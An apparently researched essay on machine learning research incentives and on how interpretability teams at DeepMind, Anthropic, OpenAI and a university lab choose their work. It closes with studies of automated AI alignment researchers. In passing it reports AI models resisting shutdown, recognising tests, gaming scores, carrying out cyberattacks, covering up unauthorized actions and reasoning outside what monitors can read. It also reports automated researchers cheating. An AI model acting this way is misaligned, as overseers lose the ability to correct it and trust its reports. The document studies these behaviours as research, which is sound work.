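This would explain why Birhane and colleagues found applications mostly in introductions, and why Jeffares and van der Schaar find that most papers on phenomena treat practical purpose as an afterthought. But optimistic authors might write the same introductions without pressure from reviewers. Someone could test this by comparing drafts posted before review with the accepted versions. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so they could also count how often a new claim about usefulness follows a reviewer's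 request for one. Rejected papers would be harder to study, because their reviews become public only if the authors agree.

In 1976, Drew McDermott warned AI researchers that "if we can't criticize ourselves, someone else will save us the trouble". Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) quote him in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, which describes four bad habits in machine learning papers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and using technical words loosely.

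Reviewers' demands can encourage at least two of these. If a reviewer wants a gain, an author may add several components and tune them together until the score rises, without finding out which one helped. If a reviewer wants theory, the author may add a theorem about a much simpler system. Shazeer instead admitted in the SwiGLU paper that he couldn't explain the gain, and the paper still became influential.

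Later work suggests the problems persist. Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, repeat Nakkiran and Belkin's complaint about the low standing of experimental science and say it still applies. Karl and colleagues (2024), who argue for publishing negative results, observe that people often consider a method worth publishing because it performs well. In interpretability, where good performance is less often the test, Joshi and colleagues' audit still found many loosely worded claims. None of these papers measures how much reviewers are to blame.

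### Proposed remedies

Nakkiran and Belkin proposed that conferences create a subject area for the experimental science of machine learning, with its own best paper award. They would exclude papers that are mainly about theory or applications, since both already have support. Eligible papers could report a surprising experiment, propose a general rule that fits many experiments, test a common belief, introduce a new measuring tool or refine a known phenomenon. Refining a phenomenon includes finding out where it occurs, isolating its causes and refuting earlier claims about it.

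They define an experiment as surprising if a reasonable share of experts, closer to 20% than to 99%, would predict its result wrongly. Many results seem obvious afterwards, so they suggest that a reviewer imagine presenting experts with either the true result or its opposite. If most experts would believe whichever they were shown, the experiment has settled something and deserves publication.

Rewarding surprise by itself is risky. Few experts would have predicted that the number of prime-valued parameters in a network follows its test accuracy, so the joke experiment that Jeffares and van der Schaar ran might meet a standard based only on surprise. Nakkiran and Belkin partly guard against this by also wanting reviewers to favour results that are general, precise and well supported. But they tell reviewers to evaluate only the claims a paper makes, and an author who claimed only that the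 two numbers moved together in two experiments would be making a true and surprising claim.

TMLR's criteria lead to a similar result. A paper claiming that training favours prime numbers should fail, because the evidence doesn't support it. A paper that only reported the match could pass if some readers found it interesting. That seems a reasonable trade-off for letting authors publish sound work on rare phenomena without inventing a use for it. But Birhane and colleagues note that employers and others use acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML to evaluate researchers, so someone looking for a job may still prefer a conference that considers impact.

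Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest giving more credit to exploratory studies, which map where a phenomenon occurs before anyone tries to explain it. Herrmann and colleagues go further and argue that most empirical research in machine learning should count as exploratory. Authors who can call a study exploratory have less reason to present a guess as a tested hypothesis. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, has taken a step in this direction with a separate section for "non-conventional contributions" in its 2026 review form.

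Preregistration helps with the next stage, when researchers test a specific hypothesis. Authors who publish their plan in advance can't quietly change the hypothesis to fit the results. They currently get little in return, because the NeurIPS guidelines and the ICML review form for 2026 don't mention preregistration. An author who preregisters a study and gets a dull answer is therefore worse off than one who searches for an exciting answer. The incentive would change much more if a conference accepted papers based on the plan, before anyone knew the results.

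Shared code for reproducing phenomena may need less help from reviewers, because people who use it will probably cite it even if a reviewer might find it unoriginal. Jeffares and van der Schaar compare it to the benchmark datasets that helped people develop new methods. Citations already reward such resources. Mosbach and colleagues found that the most cited papers outside interpretability and analysis mostly introduced popular datasets, models and methods. However, maintaining the code doesn't earn anyone a second publication, and code that stops working after two years is of little use.

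Interpretability researchers can also publish without peer review. Mosbach and colleagues point out that much mechanistic interpretability research appears as blog posts, on company websites or on forums such as LessWrong. Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders this way, and much of the debate about pragmatic interpretability took place in the comments under such posts. Authors don't need a new method or a better score to publish there, but readers decide what gets attention, and they tend to notice well-known teams more than unknown students.

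There is little evidence so far that any of these remedies changes what people study. The contribution types at NeurIPS are new, and comparing their acceptance rates would give only weak evidence, because authors choose their own type and may save their best work for one of them. NeurIPS could learn more from an experiment like its earlier ones, in which two committees judged the same papers. If one committee scored impact and the other scored only the support for each claim, the organisers could see which papers were rejected only when impact counted, and check several years later whether rejecting them would have been a loss.

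### Too many papers

Nakkiran and Belkin argued in 2022 that suppressing a surprising experiment does serious harm, while publishing an unsurprising one does little. Their claim about unsurprising experiments leaves out the time reviewers spend on each submission, and conferences have recently begun to keep some papers out of review.

AI has made it easier to write papers that need no experiments. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) to its position paper track for breaking its AI policy, and would ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The organisers relied partly on AI-detection software, so some of these decisions may be mistaken. A language model can also write a plausible paragraph about applications for any introduction, which makes such paragraphs even weaker evidence that a result is useful.

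ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions, and limits "new authors", people who have never published at a major conference in AI or a related field, to one. The limit of 20 affects very few people, but the limit of one could particularly affect research on phenomena, which Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend to newcomers because it requires little computing power and mostly textbook knowledge. A newcomer with a single submission may prefer to use it for a new method with a better benchmark score, which reviewers already know how to judge.

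## How laboratories and research groups divide their effort

A student usually needs conference papers to get a job. Research teams inside AI companies depend on them less, because the company pays their salaries and can publish their work itself. These teams therefore have more freedom to work on what they think matters. Over the year from December 2025, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both announced that they were moving towards work with nearer-term practical benefits.

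### Google DeepMind's change of course

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. Their team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, hoping this would eventually make AI safer. It now works directly on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and picks problems its members are unusually well placed to solve.

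One reason for the change was that models had become more interesting to study. Some now recognise tests, exploit flaws in how people score them, or show hints of scheming, all of which were rare in earlier models. Researchers had also become better at deliberately training such behaviour into a model, which gives them a case where they already know the right answer.

The team was also disappointed by how little progress it and others had made towards full understanding. Models seem to spread concepts over several layers. They may also take many turns, use tools and sample their words partly at random, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction. Sparse autoencoders leave an error that shows no sign of going away, and it isn't just noise, because larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones missed. When researchers switch off one component, others may compensate.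 Some models are designed to be easier to interpret, but the team sees no sign that anyone will be able to build them cheaply enough at the frontier.

The team thinks networks have some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It credits past successes to the clear structure and is willing to leave much of the rest unexplained. This is probably its biggest sacrifice, because dangerous behaviour could depend on the messy part. Hendrycks and Hiscott had made a similar complaint about short explanations.

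The team answers "Maybe?" to the question "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" It accepts that it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but feels more hopeful about making AGI go well. Its work used to be limited to understanding models by looking inside them. Now it will also use a model's internals without learning much about how the model works, as in steering, and will try to understand a model without looking inside, for example by reading its written reasoning.

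### Focused and exploratory projects

In what the team calls a focused project, researchers choose a proxy task near the start and work until they solve it. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang wanted to control what a model learns from fine-tuning when every training example contains a misleading cue. They kept this task throughout but changed datasets and tried several methods that failed, including removing unwanted concepts from the gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters. They succeeded by removing the directions for those concepts from the model's activations during training. They could use this, for instance, to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

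An exploratory project starts from curiosity, and the team surrounds it with rules:

1. Start in a setting that looks useful from several points of view, such as reasoning models or real cases of deception.
2. Explore freely for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks, and steps back every few days to ask what the main idea is.
3. Look for an objective test of whatever has turned up. Researchers may invent the test after they have the finding.
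4. If there is no test, stop. Anyone who wants to continue should set a second time limit, and should do this only once.

Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin followed roughly this path under the team's supervision in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They wanted to find out what a base model learns when it is trained further to become a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

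They began with a simple comparison. At each token of the reasoning model's written solutions, they measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One way to write it is

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w))

where p(w) is the reasoning model's probability for token w and q(w) is the base model's. Suppose the only choices are "Wait" and one other word. If the reasoning model gives "Wait" a probability of 50% and the base model gives it 45%, D is about 0.005. If the base model gives it only 1%, D is about 1.6, more than 300 times as large. A few real disagreements therefore stand out clearly from many small ones.

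Venhoff and Arcuschin found that large differences were rare and mostly occurred at the beginnings of certain sentences, including those that start with "Wait", where the model goes back to reconsider a step. The base model was fairly good at continuing a solution that already included the "Wait". They guessed that it could already backtrack but was bad at identifying when to do so. The timing is difficult because a model gets stuck if it backtracks too rarely and goes in circles if it backtracks too often.

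To test the idea, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution and the reasoning model only decided when to backtrack. At those points, they steered the base model towards backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. It has no obvious use as a product, because running it requires the reasoning model anyway. But the experiment could have failed, because telling the base model when to backtrack would have helped little if reasoning training had mainly taught new skills.

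The researchers started with a simple measurement, as the team advises. The team suggests spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything elaborate. Each layer of complexity adds another setting to tune and another place for bugs, which matters more on large models, where experiments are slow. The advice applies even to researchers who picked a problem because they thought only interpretability could solve it, since they may be wrong.

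The team also describes a compromise between the two types of project, which it often recommends to less experienced researchers. They start in a promising setting, adopt a tentative task and reconsider it after a few days. The team did this with records of Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. For one tentative task, the team looked for strange behaviour and found some, including the remark "My trust in reality is fading". For another, it looked for and found signs that the model knew people were testing it. The team says its work was much less productive before it had a goal in mind.

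These histories illustrate the rules better than they test them, because the team mostly chose projects that worked and calls several of the histories "stylised". Christina Lu's project on the character a chatbot plays also fits the rules badly. It went on for a month or two before it had a clear goal, but a two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended it after four weeks. The team does say that the right limit varies from project to project, but that makes the limit less of a rule.

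### What the DeepMind approach assumes

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* bases its approach on the premises that the main priority is to make AGI go well and that the work should pay off within about ten years. The team thinks either premise alone justifies some of its recommendations. Researchers who only want to understand networks would have less need to explain how their work makes AI safer, but the team would still want them to check their insights with objective tasks.

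The ten-year figure isn't a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The team would want shorter steps even if AGI were 20 years away, because it believes research with frequent feedback makes faster progress for the same effort. It gives extra weight to work that yields benefits within two to five years, partly because AGI might come that soon.

The belief about feedback matters most here, since it is supposed to hold whatever someone expects about AGI. The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supports it. But the theory of infinitely wide networks developed for years before anyone used it to tune a large model, and during that time theorists could still get feedback by checking whether their proofs were correct. Frequent feedback seems valuable, but it doesn't always have to come from a practical task.

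### Anthropic's free exploration and its new priorities

In 2025 Jack Lindsey led a group of five people at Anthropic who worked much more loosely. They picked a question or behaviour that interested them and tried whatever methods came to mind, such as features, probes, steering and writing the first words of a model's answer for it, until they understood what was happening. Their work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that objective tasks were useful as a final check but not very helpful earlier in a project.

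A group that works like this can't promise results in any given month. Lindsey's group could accept this risk because its early access to new models and their private training records gave it a good chance of finding something.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change across Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had mainly pursued a long-term programme to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had moved a long way towards work that it expects to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise, and has begun research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

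Part of the reason is that reading a model's reasoning may be becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model does more of its thinking without writing it down, people who read only its words will miss more problems, so monitors that inspect its activations are more urgently needed.

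The team also has more incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced it. They then have to explain this to the public. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability. He also wants the team to help predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

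Both companies have therefore become more practical, but for different reasons, so they favor different tools. When the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini resisted being shut down, reading the model's reasoning and changing the prompt was enough. Lindsey is preparing for future models on which those methods won't work. The simplest method that works on such a model may be one that examines its activations, and researchers would need to have developed it beforehand.

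It can also be hard to separate the practical work from the basic science. Anthropic describes its interpretability researchers as increasingly studying real models to learn how they think and why they behave as they do. One of their studies found what they call a mental workspace in Claude, which holds thoughts that don't appear in its output. This is a scientific finding, but someone building a monitor would also want to know where to look for such thoughts.

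An 18-month limit affects which questions a team asks more than how it answers them, so Lindsey's colleagues could still explore freely. But the team now has to fit questions that might take five years to answer into whatever time it leaves for basic science.

### The slower bet at OpenAI

Leo Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* four days after the DeepMind post. When a commenter welcomed OpenAI and DeepMind's pursuit of complementary approaches, Gao replied that the post was a personal opinion and didn't necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team. The post explains why someone would work on circuits, but it is little evidence of how OpenAI divides its staff between circuits and other work.

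Gao is betting that what people learn from small models will help them with larger ones. For example, they might notice recurring structures and use them to make their methods more efficient. A method that is far too expensive for the largest models could therefore still be a necessary step. But people who work this way have little to offer someone investigating an incident today.

Gao and the DeepMind team both think that open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, and that a field also needs good feedback to stay healthy. They disagree about what to measure.

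Gao lists other ambitious programmes. Researchers at Anthropic developed circuit tracing, which sacrifices some rigour to work on frontier models. Other groups split a network's weights into simpler pieces, or use singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that may explain how models generalise. One commenter proposed a new laboratory that would fully explain one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four.

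### Three aims in a university laboratory

David Bau divides his university laboratory's research by purpose. The aim he calls adversarial is the most pragmatic. A model's output may differ from what it represents internally, so he wants interpretability to work as a lie detector. His examples include finding a model's hidden objectives and discovering which topics it has learned to avoid. He also includes the more basic question of how a model represents other people's beliefs. Researchers need to answer it because hiding something isn't necessarily lying, and to show that a model is lying they may have to trace an intention to create a false belief.

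The empowerment aim is to help people keep learning in a world full of capable AI. Bau asks whether using AI will "make us all dumb" and hopes that people can use interpretability to learn things that only AI systems have discovered so far. The scientific aim is to find out how models represent facts, functions and meaning.

Bau ranks empowerment first and says there isn't enough of it. The paper he recommends on the subject, by Lisa Schut, didn't come from his laboratory. His ranking is therefore partly a hope for the future, not a record of how his students have spent their time.

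The categories also overlap. Bau lists the 2022 work by Meng and colleagues on finding and editing facts in a language model as science, while Orgad and colleagues use it as an example of highly actionable research. A laboratory can have both aims without assigning every project to just one, but a student whose project could serve either aim still has to decide what to try next.

### How access changes the choice

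The DeepMind team says its advice also applies outside AI companies, and that simple methods especially help people with less computing power. This is true of the methods, but outsiders have less access to the settings the team prefers to study. The team recommends being among the first to study a new behaviour, preferably one few others have noticed. A university group can't read Gemini 3 Pro's training records, and can usually study a frontier model only through its outputs, after its developers have already examined it.

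Companies also lack access to the internals of one another's models. After the DeepMind team published its explanation of shutdown resistance, Palisade Research found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even when the prompt gave shutdown clear priority. Without that access, the DeepMind team could only guess that models trained mainly for coding might treat the shutdown script as a puzzle.

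University researchers can get around part of this. They can fine-tune an open model on invented documents so that it behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it, then study the behaviour with full access to the model's internals. They can also work with a company, as Venhoff and Arcuschin did through MATS. For students without these options, it makes sense to choose questions that don't depend on the newest model. Research on how networks store facts or represent meaning, for example, can start from an open model a few years old.

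They also have less reason to do work that companies will pay for anyway. An AI company has an obvious interest in finding out why its own model attacked someone's computer. It has less interest in publishing a method that anyone can use to check its claims, or in answering a basic question when the answer would help its competitors equally. Public and charitable funders could reasonably give more weight to such methods and questions, even if they agree with the DeepMind team about which research is most useful overall.

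### What the two camps still disagree about

According to Wiblin, interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, so there are now enough people to pursue several approaches. The DeepMind team says ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several. Gao's first critic in the comments wanted the field to keep most of the ambitious programmes. A supporter of Gao thought pragmatic interpretability was "great" and objected only to the field abandoning ambitious work entirely.

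The argument is therefore mostly about what the marginal researcher should do, meaning the next person who could go either way. A simple invented model shows why people can agree about this and still disagree about the field. Suppose that P people do pragmatic work and A people do ambitious work, and that the total value is

V = 2√P + √A

The square roots mean that each extra person on one side adds less than the person before. With equal numbers on both sides, one more pragmatic researcher is worth twice as much as one more ambitious researcher. For a field of 300 people:

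| | Pragmatic | Ambitious | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 150 | 150 | 36.7 |
| Best division | 240 | 60 | 38.7 |
| Everyone takes the advice | 300 | 0 | 34.6 |

The advice to become more pragmatic is right for only the first 90 of the 150 people who might follow it. If all 150 do, the field ends up worse off than if nobody had given the advice.

Suppose someone else thinks pragmatic work is only 1.2 times as productive. The best division is then about 177 to 123, so only 27 people should move. Both people would give the next researcher the same advice, but they would disagree about when to stop giving it. To know when to stop, they would also need to know how many people are already on each side.

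Not everyone will follow the same advice. Many researchers prefer curiosity-driven work, and people can change course when they see others leaving one side. But this correction would be slow, because the skills and tools for a research programme take years to build. Researchers' decisions also aren't independent, since a large company can move a whole team at once. Anthropic had been pursuing one of the main ambitious programmes on Gao's list, and a year later its team had also turned towards nearer-term work. OpenAI researchers and university groups may therefore matter more to the ambitious side than they did when Gao wrote.

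The square-root assumption may also be wrong. If an ambitious programme needs 50 people with shared tools before it produces much, leaving 20 people on it could be worse than either supporting it properly or closing it. People who think the field should keep some ambitious work rarely say how much would be enough.

Gao's supporter and the DeepMind team also disagree about how long to wait for results. The supporter was willing to give a programme ten years, while the team especially values results that arrive much sooner. If dangerous systems arrive in three years, work that would take people ten years will come too late unless AI can do most of it faster.

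### AI researchers and the questions they can score

Anthropic has started to test how much research AI can do by itself. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether language models could help align their successors. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The copies beat a human team on the study's measure, but The Decoder reported in its headline that the results "vanished in production".

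A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five AI researchers worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, saw the scores and tried again. Each method could use about half an hour on one graphics processor.

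For each test, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has achieved half of the possible improvement. Each problem's score was the geometric mean of the improvements on its three to five tests, so it was zero if even one test showed no improvement. Any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities was rejected, and one test was kept hidden from the AI researchers to check that the improvement was real.

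For comparison, 28 people spent up to eight hours developing methods. They had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the AI researchers achieved 85% of the possible improvement on average across several runs, while the methods from six human researchers averaged 20%.

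The comparison favours the AI researchers in several ways. Their result is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 3 percentage points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. That gain is too small to explain the difference on deception, but people also had no chance to see their scores and try again. This matters a lot because the score is a geometric mean, so a good idea that fails one test gets zero and its inventor can't fix it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea got a valid score above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest.

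The check on general abilities was also fairly weak. All ten winning methods lowered the models' scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but these drops were within the margin of error. The improvements in behaviour are better established. They carried over to the hidden tests and to larger models, and mostly showed up in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

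In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on the conversation test, close to the 72% scored by the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

Running AI researchers is much cheaper than paying human ones. Each costs about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processors, so five working for 48 hours cost about $960. One person paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours. A company that wants to fix a problem it can already measure has little reason to start by asking people for ideas.

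Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the tests, let AI search for methods, and then refine the best ones. If this happens, automation will free people to work on things nobody can score yet. The tests will still need human attention. In their results, when the AI researchers improved a model on just one test, the improvement didn't generalise, so someone has to find several tests that measure the same problem in different ways. A new or rare failure may have no test, which leaves the AI researchers with no score to improve.

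Cheaper research on problems with benchmarks could draw resources away from problems without them. A manager with a fixed budget can now buy hundreds of attempts to improve a score for the price of one person's uncertain exploration. The two kinds of work also compete for graphics processors. And someone who studies a problem without a benchmark waits longer for impressive-looking results, while colleagues who have one can report progress every day.

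The AI researchers still relied heavily on published human work. On the problem of flattery, 98% of their methods followed the same approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the improvement fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. Giving the AI researchers a new human starting idea made no difference, but they had read the human literature either way. If companies stopped paying people to develop new approaches, the AI researchers might keep doing well for a while, until they had used up the existing ones.

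Much of Gao's programme already has scores, such as how small a circuit researchers can find without hurting performance, and AI systems could try thousands of ways to improve them. Automation might therefore help ambitious interpretability more than the free exploration that Lindsey's group used to do, so its benefits may not divide neatly between the pragmatic and ambitious camps. It would also increase the pressure to game those scores. Chen and colleagues found that 39 of 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier result. An AI system that had to find small circuits might do the same, or find small circuits that no person can understand.
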